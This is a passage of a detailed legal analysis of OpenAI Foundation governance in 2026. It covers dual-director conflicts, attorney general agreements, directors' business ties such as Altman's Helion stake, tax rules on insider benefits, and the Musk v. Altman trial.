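The second person on that committee is very important because the amended section 144 requires at least two disinterested directors. For the ten months until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a company seat. His vote alone would have met the conditions in the 2016 bylaws, which required a majority of the disinterested directors, however few there were, but it would not have met the new statutory condition. Unless the board could show that some dual directors had no real conflict in a particular deal, any contract between the Foundation and the company during that period would have had to be justified as fair. If either Kolter or Christiano resigned, or had a conflict of his own, the Foundation would be back in that position.

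Under the 2016 bylaws, no committee, even one made up of the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, could approve a matter that had to go to the members, including a sale of substantially all the charity's assets. Selling the Foundation's whole stake in the company, the decision involving the most money, would therefore go to the members. Under those bylaws, the members are the same eleven directors, nine of whom sit on both boards.

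### Who would bargain for the company?

The company has the same problem in a more extreme form. Every known member of its board is also a Foundation director, so the board could not appoint even one known member to negotiate who owed nothing to the other side. This matters to investors because Delaware treats a stockholder with the right to choose most of a board as a controlling stockholder, and the Foundation can choose the whole board. Under the amended section 144, directors can protect a deal with a controlling stockholder by giving a disinterested committee the power to negotiate and reject it. The company would have to appoint new directors without Foundation seats before it could form that committee.

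The company could instead ask its other stockholders to approve the deal. That would probably be the better choice for a deal over Class N rights, since Microsoft and the employees who hold stock can vote in their own interest. The Foundation's beneficiaries have no vote, which is a reason to take more care when approving the deal on the Foundation's behalf.

The Foundation could appoint Kolter and Christiano to negotiate that bargain, with their own lawyers and financial adviser, and the dual directors could promise in advance not to approve anything the two had rejected. The California agreement leaves any decision to give up the Class N shares to the Foundation's board, so the full board would probably have to vote on the committee's recommendation. An executive who is not a director, such as the finance chief, could negotiate for the company, and its stockholders could then vote on the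 deal. The attorneys general would still get their 21 days' notice. This process is roughly what the court in *Weinberger* thought UOP should have used.

### When there is no deal to step out of

Recusal works only when a decision comes before a board, and much of what could go wrong between the Foundation and the company would never appear on an agenda. If the company lobbies against an AI safety bill, for example, it signs no contract with the Foundation, so no director has to recuse themselves, and the Foundation's board doesn't discuss whether to object.

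Grants can also create conflicts. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's AI resilience program might avoid funding research that could expose risks in OpenAI's models, because the findings could cost the company money. It might also favor retraining programs that teach people to use ChatGPT. A director on both boards could sincerely vote for such a program. A conflict policy that covered only contracts between the two organizations would not cover the grant, because the company would not be a party to it.

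The board will consider these questions only if a director raises them. Under the 2016 bylaws, the charity's president or any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. If that rule still applies, Kolter could not have called a meeting alone. He and Christiano, the second Foundation-only director, can now call one to discuss the company's lobbying, though they cannot make the board act on it.

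### Did Christiano's appointment meet the deadline?

The two attorneys general worded their demand for a second Foundation-only director differently. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for "at least two directors" without a company seat by late October 2026. Christiano's arrival in September met that condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, still described him as a board member on 17 November.

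California's wording is less clear. Under paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's agreement, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. If "current" means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, one of the existing dual directors had to give up a company seat. None of them gave up a company seat while staying on the Foundation's board. Christiano would not count on this reading, having not been a director in 2025, so OpenAI missed the deadline. If "current" means a director in office when the year ended, OpenAI met it.

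The stricter reading fits the word better, and it fits OpenAI's earlier plan for a dual director to give up a company seat. But the purpose of paragraph 14 was surely to give the Foundation another director who owed no duties to the company's stockholders, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well as someone who has spent a year approving the company's plans. One critic, Not For Private Gain, had urged the Foundation in November 2025 to appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise, because the existing directors had joined to do a different job.

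Bonta is the only outsider who could enforce paragraph 14, and he is not known to have objected. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to both attorneys general. Bonta would have little to gain by arguing that Christiano was the wrong kind of independent director. But he could reasonably have asked for a written amendment, because a charity that is allowed to change the terms of one promise without asking may try to change others.

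Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) also confused Christiano's position, reporting that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. If that were true, he would be a tenth dual director and OpenAI would have missed both deadlines. The Foundation's notice and Christiano's statement that he was joining the "nonprofit board" are better evidence of which seat he holds.

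Constantin reported that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, compared with the 4% he had given in September for a catastrophic loss of control. Christiano also said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." A director of the company might hold the same opinion, but would have to consider how saying it in public could affect stockholders, a duty Christiano does not have.

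Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. According to the Foundation's notice, he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal works at the center because other staff can do that work, but the Foundation has no one to replace nine directors if they recuse themselves.

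### Observers

Paragraph 10 of the California agreement lets Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. He cannot vote, and the paragraph does not let him put items on the agenda.

An observer's advantage over a voting director is that he hears the company's plans without owing its stockholders a director's duties, so he can focus solely on what those plans mean for the mission. This could become awkward in a negotiation, because Kolter would be entitled to listen while the company's board discussed how little to offer the Foundation. He could then report the figure to the Foundation's side, which is close to *Weinberger* in reverse. The company would therefore have good reason to hold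 that discussion outside the boardroom.

Christiano's observer seat has a weaker basis. Paragraph 14 requires only that the second director serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and gives that person no right to attend the company's meetings. OpenAI promised the seat on its website, and the Foundation confirmed it when appointing him. The company could probably take the seat away without breaching the agreement, and he would then depend on Kolter and the dual directors to learn what the company's board was doing.

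### Training for two sets of duties

Paragraph 21 requires every dual director to attend annual training on the duties they owe on each board. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance. Kolter and Christiano do not have to attend.

Training is a modest but reasonable remedy. Most of these directors have spent their careers in business, where a good director focuses on stockholders. A good lawyer could teach them in an hour to say which board they are acting for, to recognize a deal between the two, and to keep separate minutes. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the training would focus on managing dual loyalties.

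The chief compliance officer is an odd choice of teacher, however, because the officer works for the company, and the most useful lesson for a dual director is when to act against the company's wishes. A compliance officer might teach that honestly, and the outside lawyers may help. But the Foundation could have hired its own lawyer, at a trivial cost for a charity with a stake worth more than $100 billion.

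A bigger problem is the training's stated aim, which, according to paragraph 21, is to ensure that dual directors' "duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests." This is correct for the Foundation's board, and for the company's board on safety and security, but not for the rest of the company's business, where the balancing duty applies. A director who took the sentence literally could breach her duty to the company by ignoring its investors. If the trainers explain the balancing duty correctly, they will be teaching something that the paragraph seems to rule out.

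The two can be reconciled if "private or other interests" means the directors' own interests and those of any particular investor they favor. The paragraph also refers to directors' duties "with respect to each board", which suggests that Bonta's office knew the duties differed. Still, an agreement about keeping two sets of duties apart should have described both accurately.

### What outsiders cannot check

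In its September 2026 review, written before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) presumed that OpenAI was complying with paragraph 21 but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the training had happened. OpenAI has not released the details of its conflict of interest policy either. The group asked OpenAI to use its first annual report to describe occasions when the two duties clashed and what the directors decided.

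OpenAI has not disclosed whether any dual director has ever recused themselves from a Foundation decision about the company. It also has not published the agreement under which the company provides the Foundation with staff and technology. The two organizations share directors, so *Weinberger* and section 144 are directly relevant to that agreement. The Foundation's board makes the final decision about what the Foundation needs, but most of its directors must also consider how much the company can provide.

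The most important missing fact is whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. *Not For Private Gain* asked for this too. A company lawyer signed the California agreement for the charity, but that proves little because other lawyers may have advised it. Kolter and Christiano are computer scientists and would need legal advice to judge whether a contract gave away too much. A lawyer employed by the other party would have the same divided allegiance as the dual directors. Separate counsel would cost far less than restructuring the boards, and the Foundation could announce it in a sentence.

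### How much overlap is too much?

OpenAI argues that shared directors prevent fragmented governance, and its case rests on more than convenience. A Foundation director with a vote at the company can oppose a bad plan before the company spends money on it. If the Foundation only appointed other people to the company's board, it would have to find out about the plan, decide that it was bad enough to act on, and replace a director. Two separate boards might also spend their time fighting, each with its own lawyers, while the company made its real decisions elsewhere.

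The events of November 2023 offer some support for OpenAI's view, since the charity's directors gained no strength from their distance from the company. The charity had full legal control at the time, but its directors still lost the dispute, partly because they understood the company's staff and investors so poorly.

Critics reply that overlap on this scale undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that even well-informed and conscientious directors would find it difficult to keep track of which role they were in. That seems right, because a director on both boards probably hears about revenue, rivals and hiring far more often than about the charity's purpose, and is unlikely to forget all of it when the Foundation's meeting begins.

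The group added that the directors might eventually be unable to separate the two loyalties, and that the board's willingness to recognize and fix this would be among the most consequential tests of its loyalty. Recognizing the problem would be difficult because it would depend on the same directors whose judgment is in doubt.

OpenAI's argument justifies having perhaps four or five shared directors, but not nine out of eleven. If four of the nine gave up their company seats, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have no conflict, enough to form a quorum and win a vote without the rest. The company would keep five directors who knew the Foundation well, and the Foundation could fill the four empty seats with people who served only the company and could form the independent committee it now lacks. If no dual director gave up a seat, the Foundation would need ten Foundation-only directors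 to get the same result, making a board of nineteen, which is too large to work well. Both attorneys general set a minimum of two Foundation-only directors but no maximum, so the Foundation could make the change without asking either of them.

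## Directors' outside business interests

An outside business interest puts a director's own financial interests, or her employer's, in conflict with the charity's. A director who sits on the boards of both the charity and the company faces a different conflict, because she can favor one organization over the other without gaining anything herself. If she leaves the company's board, she no longer owes duties to its stockholders, but she may still own or run a business that deals with OpenAI.

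In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on both boards. Directors with such ties made up half of the Foundation's board before Vélez and Vince joined in July, and now hold six of its eleven seats. A Delaware court asks whether a director's interest matters to the particular decision under challenge, so these ties do not give the majority a conflict in every decision.

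### An unpublished policy

OpenAI announced a stronger conflict of interest policy in March 2024 but has not disclosed its details. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states only that the charity had a written policy, required directors, officers and key employees to disclose possible conflicts every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. These are answers to yes-or-no questions, and a charity that let conflicted directors vote could give the same answers.

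Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 were uneasy that they knew so little about his startup investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. After he returned, the new board created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' possible conflicts of interest. On 8 May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee and for every conflict policy OpenAI had used since 2015. It wanted to know whether charitable money could raise the value of companies in which insiders hold stakes.

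Paragraph 16 of the agreement with the California Attorney General requires "robust" conflict policies but does not specify what they must contain. It also requires the company, but not the Foundation, to have three committees made up only of independent directors: Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

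### Who counts as independent

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and lets the company's own board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise his judgment. The company has nine known directors, so it needs five who are independent. It would have eight if only Altman failed the test, and three if all six directors with commercial ties did. To reach five without Altman, the board must find that at least two of the other five directors with ties are independent, and paragraph 15 does not require those five to abstain from that decision.

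Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15. That seems too harsh a reading of the text, because the paragraph requires only an honest finding by the board. But OpenAI has not published the standard its board applies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the finding was reasonable. The 2016 bylaws excluded anyone with a material financial interest in OpenAI's business partners from the charity's audit committee. The company could apply the same rule to its own Audit & Risk Committee and still have three directors to serve on it.

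A public offering might subject directors to a stock exchange's independence rules. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director who works for a customer is not independent if, in any of the past three years, the customer paid the listed company more than $1 million or 2% of the customer's own revenue, whichever is greater. A startup that builds its product on OpenAI's models could easily spend more than 2% of its revenue on them, while a bank as large as BNY would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to pass the limit. Nasdaq sets the limit at 5% of the listed company's revenue instead, so few customers would reach it. But both exchanges exempt a company from the independent-majority rule if one stockholder has more than half of the votes for directors. The Foundation's Class N shares could qualify the company for this exemption, which would leave paragraph 15 as the main requirement.

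### Altman and Helion

Altman owns roughly a third of Helion Energy, a startup trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026 and invested $375 million in 2021. According to GeekWire, which covered his testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, his stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. At the time, he held more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, most of it in Helion.

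OpenAI made an agreement with Helion in 2024 that gave OpenAI the chance to buy power later, and a second agreement followed in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. The House Oversight Committee noted that this was more than six times Helion's previous valuation. At that price, a third of Helion would have been worth over $11 billion on paper.

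OpenAI declined to invest but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) reports that Helion used this deal to attract other investors. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* put OpenAI's guaranteed share at 12.5% of Helion's production. If both figures are right, Helion would have to supply 400 gigawatts by 2035, about 30% of current US generating capacity. Helion's first commercial plant was still under construction in May, so the contract probably did more to help Helion attract investors than to help OpenAI secure power. OpenAI can therefore increase Altman's wealth without paying Helion anything.

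Altman has responded that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion and that OpenAI had never bought power from it. Helion also told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and that he left its board so the two companies could explore partnerships. Leaving the board ended his duties to Helion's stockholders but did not reduce his financial interest, which was the larger conflict.

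Other cases involve smaller stakes. In the summer of 2025, according to the Journal, Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office had invested, about working with OpenAI on data centers in space. He also helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he owned a significant stake in it. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. A board that knows about a conflict may reasonably want the conflicted person's knowledge, but under *Stern* the board would have had to get it by having Altman answer the negotiators' questions rather than negotiate himself.

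### What recusal leaves in place

Altman testified that his recusal on Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Such a recusal removes his vote, so the business judgment rule will probably protect informed directors who have no interest in Helion and approve the deal.

By then, however, a chief executive can have influenced most of what the directors see. Altman reportedly suggested the $500 million investment himself, and the employees who had to study it work for him. According to reporting cited by the House Oversight Committee, some employees were unnerved by the proposal and stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Although their stated fear was of litigation rather than of Altman, the directors could still have lost frank criticism they needed. The committee also noted that Greg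 Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns part of Altman's family fund and has stakes in two startups Altman backed. Passing a decision from Altman to Brockman would therefore not necessarily give it to somebody neutral.

Recusing himself only from final decisions would also not have kept Altman's roles at OpenAI and Helion separate. He testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion's board. He would have known how badly OpenAI needed electricity and what other suppliers charged, information that would be useful to a seller of electricity. There is no evidence that he passed any of this to Helion.

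Decisions that do not directly involve Helion can affect it too. If OpenAI signs a twenty-year contract with a gas plant, Helion loses a possible customer. A recusal broad enough to cover every such contract would keep Altman from doing much of his job, so it would be better for him to sell the stake or hand it to a trustee with instructions to sell. If he does neither, independent directors could hire their own energy adviser and have the staff on any Helion deal report to them instead of to Altman.

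### Taylor and D'Angelo

Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots using OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is an OpenAI customer through Poe, which gives users access to chatbots from several developers. OpenAI counts both men as independent, and a board seat does not by itself get either company a lower price.

Taylor could leave the room if Sierra's contract came before the board, but conflicts over strategy are harder to handle. If the company's board were deciding whether to sell its own customer service agents to large retailers, which Sierra also wants as customers, Taylor would have a reason to prefer that OpenAI stay out of the market and keep selling models to Sierra cheaply. He chairs both boards, and a chair usually has considerable influence over whether a question reaches the agenda. Delaware law also forbids a director to take a business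 opportunity that belongs to the corporation, unless the corporation has given up its claim. That rule could matter if Taylor learned at an OpenAI meeting about a customer Sierra might want.

D'Angelo's position is unusual because, as Inside Philanthropy notes, he also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. A company that sells access to new models generally wants them sooner. That incentive is probably weak, since Poe can offer users rival models while they wait. But the Foundation could easily replace him on the committee with a director who has no customer relationship with OpenAI.

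### Nubank, BNY and a data center fund

OpenAI's website profiles David Vélez's Nubank and Robin Vince's BNY as customers. According to Dina, when the two men joined the board, Taylor said their business experience would help OpenAI as it "serves more businesses and people around the world". His argument is reasonable, because most large companies now buy AI, and a rule against directors from customer companies would exclude many of the executives who know how businesses use it.

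As customers, Vélez and Vince have a reason to want low prices, while stockholders want high profits. Their interests coincide when a safety measure would delay a useful model or make it more expensive, and in those cases neither group's interests are a good guide to the public's. The two directors' conflicts look weaker than Taylor's because AI is one expense among many at a large bank, while his whole business depends on AI models.

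Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers, according to Not For Private Gain. He could benefit if OpenAI committed to using more computing power, even if it did not rent it from the fund, because higher demand would make data centers more valuable. He would still have that incentive if he recused himself from the fund's own deals with OpenAI.

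### Federal limits on what insiders can gain

As Ebrahim (2026) notes, a charity's board members may not take a share of its earnings, and a charity that lets insiders do so can lose its tax exemption. This penalty is blunt, since it would mostly hurt the charity the insider had exploited. A charity must also avoid giving outsiders more than incidental private benefits.

In 1996, Congress added a more precise penalty in section 4958 of the tax code, for "excess benefit transactions," in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets back. Insiders include every voting director, anyone else with substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, their close relatives, and corporations in which such people together hold more than 35% of the votes. The insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess and must also repay the excess with interest.

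If the Foundation bought a building worth $30 million from a director for $40 million, the director would owe $2.5 million in tax and have to return the extra $10 million. If he didn't return the money in time, he would owe another $20 million in tax. Directors who knowingly approved the purchase would owe 10% of the excess, capped at $20,000 for all of them together, which is a trivial amount for most of OpenAI's directors.

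Because the Foundation is a public charity and not a private foundation, it may deal with insiders at a fair price. If people with no conflict of interest approve a deal in advance, and the board compares the price with similar deals and records its reasons at the time, the IRS must show that the price was unreasonable.

Section 4958 is hard to apply to the Helion deals because Helion dealt with the company rather than the Foundation. A charity can still be responsible for benefits provided by a corporation it controls, which for this purpose means one in which it owns more than half the stock by vote or value. The Foundation owned only about a quarter by value at the closing, but it alone appoints the company's directors, so it probably has control by vote. Another obstacle is that Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, just below the 35% that would make Helion an insider, though the tax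 authority could argue that an overpayment to Helion benefited him indirectly. The right to buy electricity may also have cost OpenAI little or nothing. If so, there would be hardly any excess to tax, however much the right raised Helion's value.

### What the charity's tax returns disclose

Coverage of the Foundation's return for 2025, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), has focused on the charity's assets and grants. The Foundation must also answer questions on the form about insider dealings and its conflict policy. The return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, shows how much those answers can leave out.

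In that return, OpenAI reported no excess benefit transactions and no business deals between the charity and its directors, their relatives, or companies in which they held more than 35%. These answers are consistent with what is known about Helion, Sierra and Quora, because the form's questions concern the charity's own transactions. The charity spent only about $7.8 million in 2024, while its subsidiaries did nearly all of OpenAI's business. The return also counts eight of the nine directors as independent, but the tax form defines independence mainly by pay and reportable transactions.

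The return gives more detail about directors' fees. Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 for an average of five hours a week, or about $540 an hour. Kolter, who joined during the year, received $53,494. The return attributes all of these directors' hours to the charity, but related organizations paid all their fees. In 2024 those organizations had the same duty to the mission as the charity did. If the company still pays Kolter, it is paying the person who can halt its releases. The Foundation could avoid this by paying its directors itself.

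The charity also reported that it had made no grants to directors, their relatives or companies they controlled. Conflicts of interest in grantmaking will matter more as the Foundation's giving grows from millions of dollars to billions, because some directors have ties to institutions that could reasonably apply for its money. Kolter works at Carnegie Mellon, Nakasone founded a security institute at Vanderbilt, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. A grant to any of these might be an excellent use of money for AI resilience, but the director with ties to the recipient should take no part in the decision.

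## Directors' duties in the Musk v. Altman trial of 2026

*Musk v. Altman* (No. 4:24-cv-04722), which Elon Musk filed in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, produced a large body of sworn evidence, including Altman's account of his recusals over Helion. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI's directors had breached their duties to the charity, because the judge had dismissed that claim a year earlier, leaving Musk's complaint as a donor about what OpenAI had done with his gift.

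### Why Musk could not sue on the charity's behalf

Musk brought the case with xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. Two of their 26 claims directly concerned directors' duties. One alleged self-dealing under California's nonprofit statute, and the other alleged that Altman and Brockman breached their fiduciary duties. Both were derivative claims, which belong to the organization. Directors normally decide whether an organization sues, and they seldom sue themselves, so the law lets a few other people sue in its name.

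For self-dealing, California gives the right to sue to the attorney general, current members, directors, officers and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk was a member until he left the board in February 2018, and Zilis was one from March 2019 to March 2023. In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that past membership was not enough. Musk and Zilis had asked Attorney General Bonta to authorize them, but he had not replied. Two months later, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected the fiduciary duty claim for the same reason.

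Delaware's case law would probably not have saved that claim. Fred Kirby's siblings and the bishop from the Sudanese relief charity could sue because colleagues had forced them off their boards, whereas Musk resigned. The ruling means that if a charity's only members are its directors, as OpenAI's were under the 2016 bylaws, a director who resigns in protest loses the right to sue. A director who thinks the board is betraying the mission should therefore sue before leaving.

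### A donor's claim about his gift

Musk could still claim breach of a charitable trust. A director's fiduciary duty comes with her position and covers everything she does with the charity's powers, while a charitable trust arises from a particular gift and covers only what the donor gave. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for cancer research and the hospital spends it on a parking garage, it has breached the trust, even if its directors had no conflict of interest and considered the decision carefully. If the directors use general funds to overpay the chairman's construction firm for the garage, they have probably breached their duty of loyalty, but no donor's terms are involved.

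Musk therefore had to prove that he gave money for a specific charitable purpose. His gifts came to about $38 million, less than the $44 million in the judge's early orders. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI answered that he had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes, which do not create a trust. There was no gift agreement, so Musk relied mostly on emails. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

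Under cross-examination, Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid creating a for-profit subsidiary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The concession hurt Musk's case, and it deserves more weight than most of the testimony because she has children with him and had joined his lawsuit.

Brockman's private notes hurt OpenAI more. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that if they switched to a for-profit within three months, "then it was a lie." He had also asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes these notes at length. They would have helped Musk even more in the fiduciary duty claim that the judge had dismissed, because a personal financial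 motive is central to a loyalty case. In the trust case, Musk first had to show what terms he had attached to his money. However, the notes record what Brockman was considering, and the founders did not create a for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

Donors traditionally had no right to enforce a charitable trust. The American Law Institute's 1959 Restatement on trusts denied them that right, but its 2012 successor recognizes it, and Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The court let the donor sue over the university's failure to appoint someone qualified. OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of his money through funds that became its legal owners once he contributed it. She held that he could still sue because the funds had passed the money on to OpenAI at his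 direction.

OpenAI also argued that California's statute did not apply because its nonprofit was a Delaware corporation. The judge disagreed, citing *Lidow*, a case about a business that the April 2025 petitioners had used for the same purpose. She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, run its main operations and allegedly broken its promises in California. No other court has come as close to deciding how far California's authority over OpenAI extends. But her ruling was about who could sue over donated assets, and it does not replace Delaware's standards for how directors must behave.

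Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before trial, according to Bulios' *Court Dismisses Part of Musk's Lawsuit*. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a "breach of fiduciary duty". Despite its name, the claim against Microsoft concerned duties that OpenAI allegedly owed to donors such as Musk under the trust, not the directors' general duties to the charity.

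Musk sought as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, and an end to the October 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. These remedies went far beyond his gift, and if he had won them all, one donor would have reversed a decision by the whole board without proving that any director had breached a fiduciary duty.

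### What the verdict decided

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had brought both claims too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

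Musk had three years to sue, as Fortune (2026) reported. He filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. He argued that he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

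The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms. It also did not consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved unfairly by hiring away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI therefore cannot cite the verdict as proof that its directors behaved properly. Musk complained that the verdict would create "a precedent to loot charities", but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether anyone had looted a charity.

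Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No decision on an appeal is known. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact such as when a person learned something. A successful appeal on timing would most likely lead to a new trial about his gift, but it would not by itself revive the fiduciary duty claim.

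The time limit on Musk's claims also depended on what he knew, so it does not protect OpenAI's directors from the attorneys general. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over charitable assets, so he could probably still challenge the charity's 2019 transfer of assets to its subsidiary until 2029, and the restructuring for several years after that. He also would not have to prove that a donor had attached terms to a gift.

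### "A grantmaking organization"

Bret Taylor's testimony is the most relevant to the Foundation's present duties, because he chairs both boards. On 12 May a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization."

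Taylor's answer poorly describes what OpenAI had promised the attorneys general less than seven months earlier. Nearly every item in Not For Private Gain's list of OpenAI's commitments concerns control of the company, and none sets a level of grants. The group thought Taylor's answer ignored those commitments and might show how OpenAI's leaders privately see the nonprofit.

The most favorable reading is that Taylor answered a narrow question accurately. The Foundation does not do safety research, and nobody expected it to. The company employs the people who test models and build safeguards, just as a hospital's doctors keep patients safe while its board oversees them. Lawyers also tell witnesses to answer only the question asked. On the same day, Zico Kolter told the jury that his committee had formally delayed models twice, so OpenAI was not hiding the Foundation's safety role.

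This reading is probably right about the first half of Taylor's answer, but it explains the second half less well. Musk's lawyers had argued that the for-profit "now effectively controls the nonprofit", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Taylor therefore had good reason to mention that the nonprofit appoints the company's board and can stop its releases. He instead called it a grantmaking organization, which suggests that he usually thinks of it that way, though a single answer under questioning is weak evidence.

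Taylor's poor choice of words did not breach a duty. His description would matter more if the Foundation's board acted on it, for example by hiring staff to give money away but none to help the safety committee. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

Altman also testified that the nonprofit's stake was worth more than $200 billion and that he could not have got that much into a nonprofit any other way, as *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* recounts. This was a good answer to the accusation that he had stolen a charity, but it does not show that the directors furthered the charity's purpose, because they also had to consider the control the charity gave up. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned whether the nonprofit's board could really hire and fire the company's executives, and showed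 the court text messages that Altman, Taylor and Satya Nadella had exchanged on the weekend after Altman's dismissal in 2023.

A plan from before the lawsuit may be better evidence of how Altman saw the charity's role. In February 2022, he shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk that tax authorities would find the charity was serving private interests. Ending the charity's control might have reduced that risk but harmed the charity's mission. The plan came more than two years before the October 2024 investments whose conditions OpenAI later cited as a reason to restructure. Investors may have added to the pressure to end the charity's control, but Altman was already considering it. In summarizing the evidence, the judge did not mention whether the other directors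 knew about the plan.

### The expert evidence

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, was one of three witnesses on 7 May who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice. He criticized the board's oversight of Altman and the value the charity received in the restructuring. OpenAI is not known to have called its own expert on nonprofit governance, and the reported challenge to Schizer came from Microsoft's lawyer.

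Schizer's fee and his reliance on Musk's version of the facts are reasons to treat his evidence with caution. Governance experts also tend to describe what a good board does, while a Delaware court asks whether directors were grossly negligent, so a board can fall well short of Schizer's standard without breaching its duty of care. His evidence would have been more relevant to the dismissed fiduciary duty claim than to the trust claim, and the jurors did not need to decide whether he was right.

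A figure in the judge's January order lends some support to his complaint about value. A witness speaking for OpenAI had testified before trial that its original for-profit subsidiary had a profit cap "north of $250 billion". Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If the cap was exactly $250 billion and the nonprofit also held 2% of the equity below it, the nonprofit's old claim would have paid more than a 26% stake once total payouts passed about $330 billion, which is below the company's $500 billion valuation at the closing.

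The threshold in 2025 was probably higher. Microsoft gained rights to as much as $12 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2023, and the second amount was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. Other investors had also joined. The payouts would have taken years to arrive, so their total is not directly comparable with a valuation. Still, the old claim might have been worth more than the stock even if OpenAI did not become one of the most valuable companies in history. A careful director would have wanted this calculation updated before voting for the exchange.

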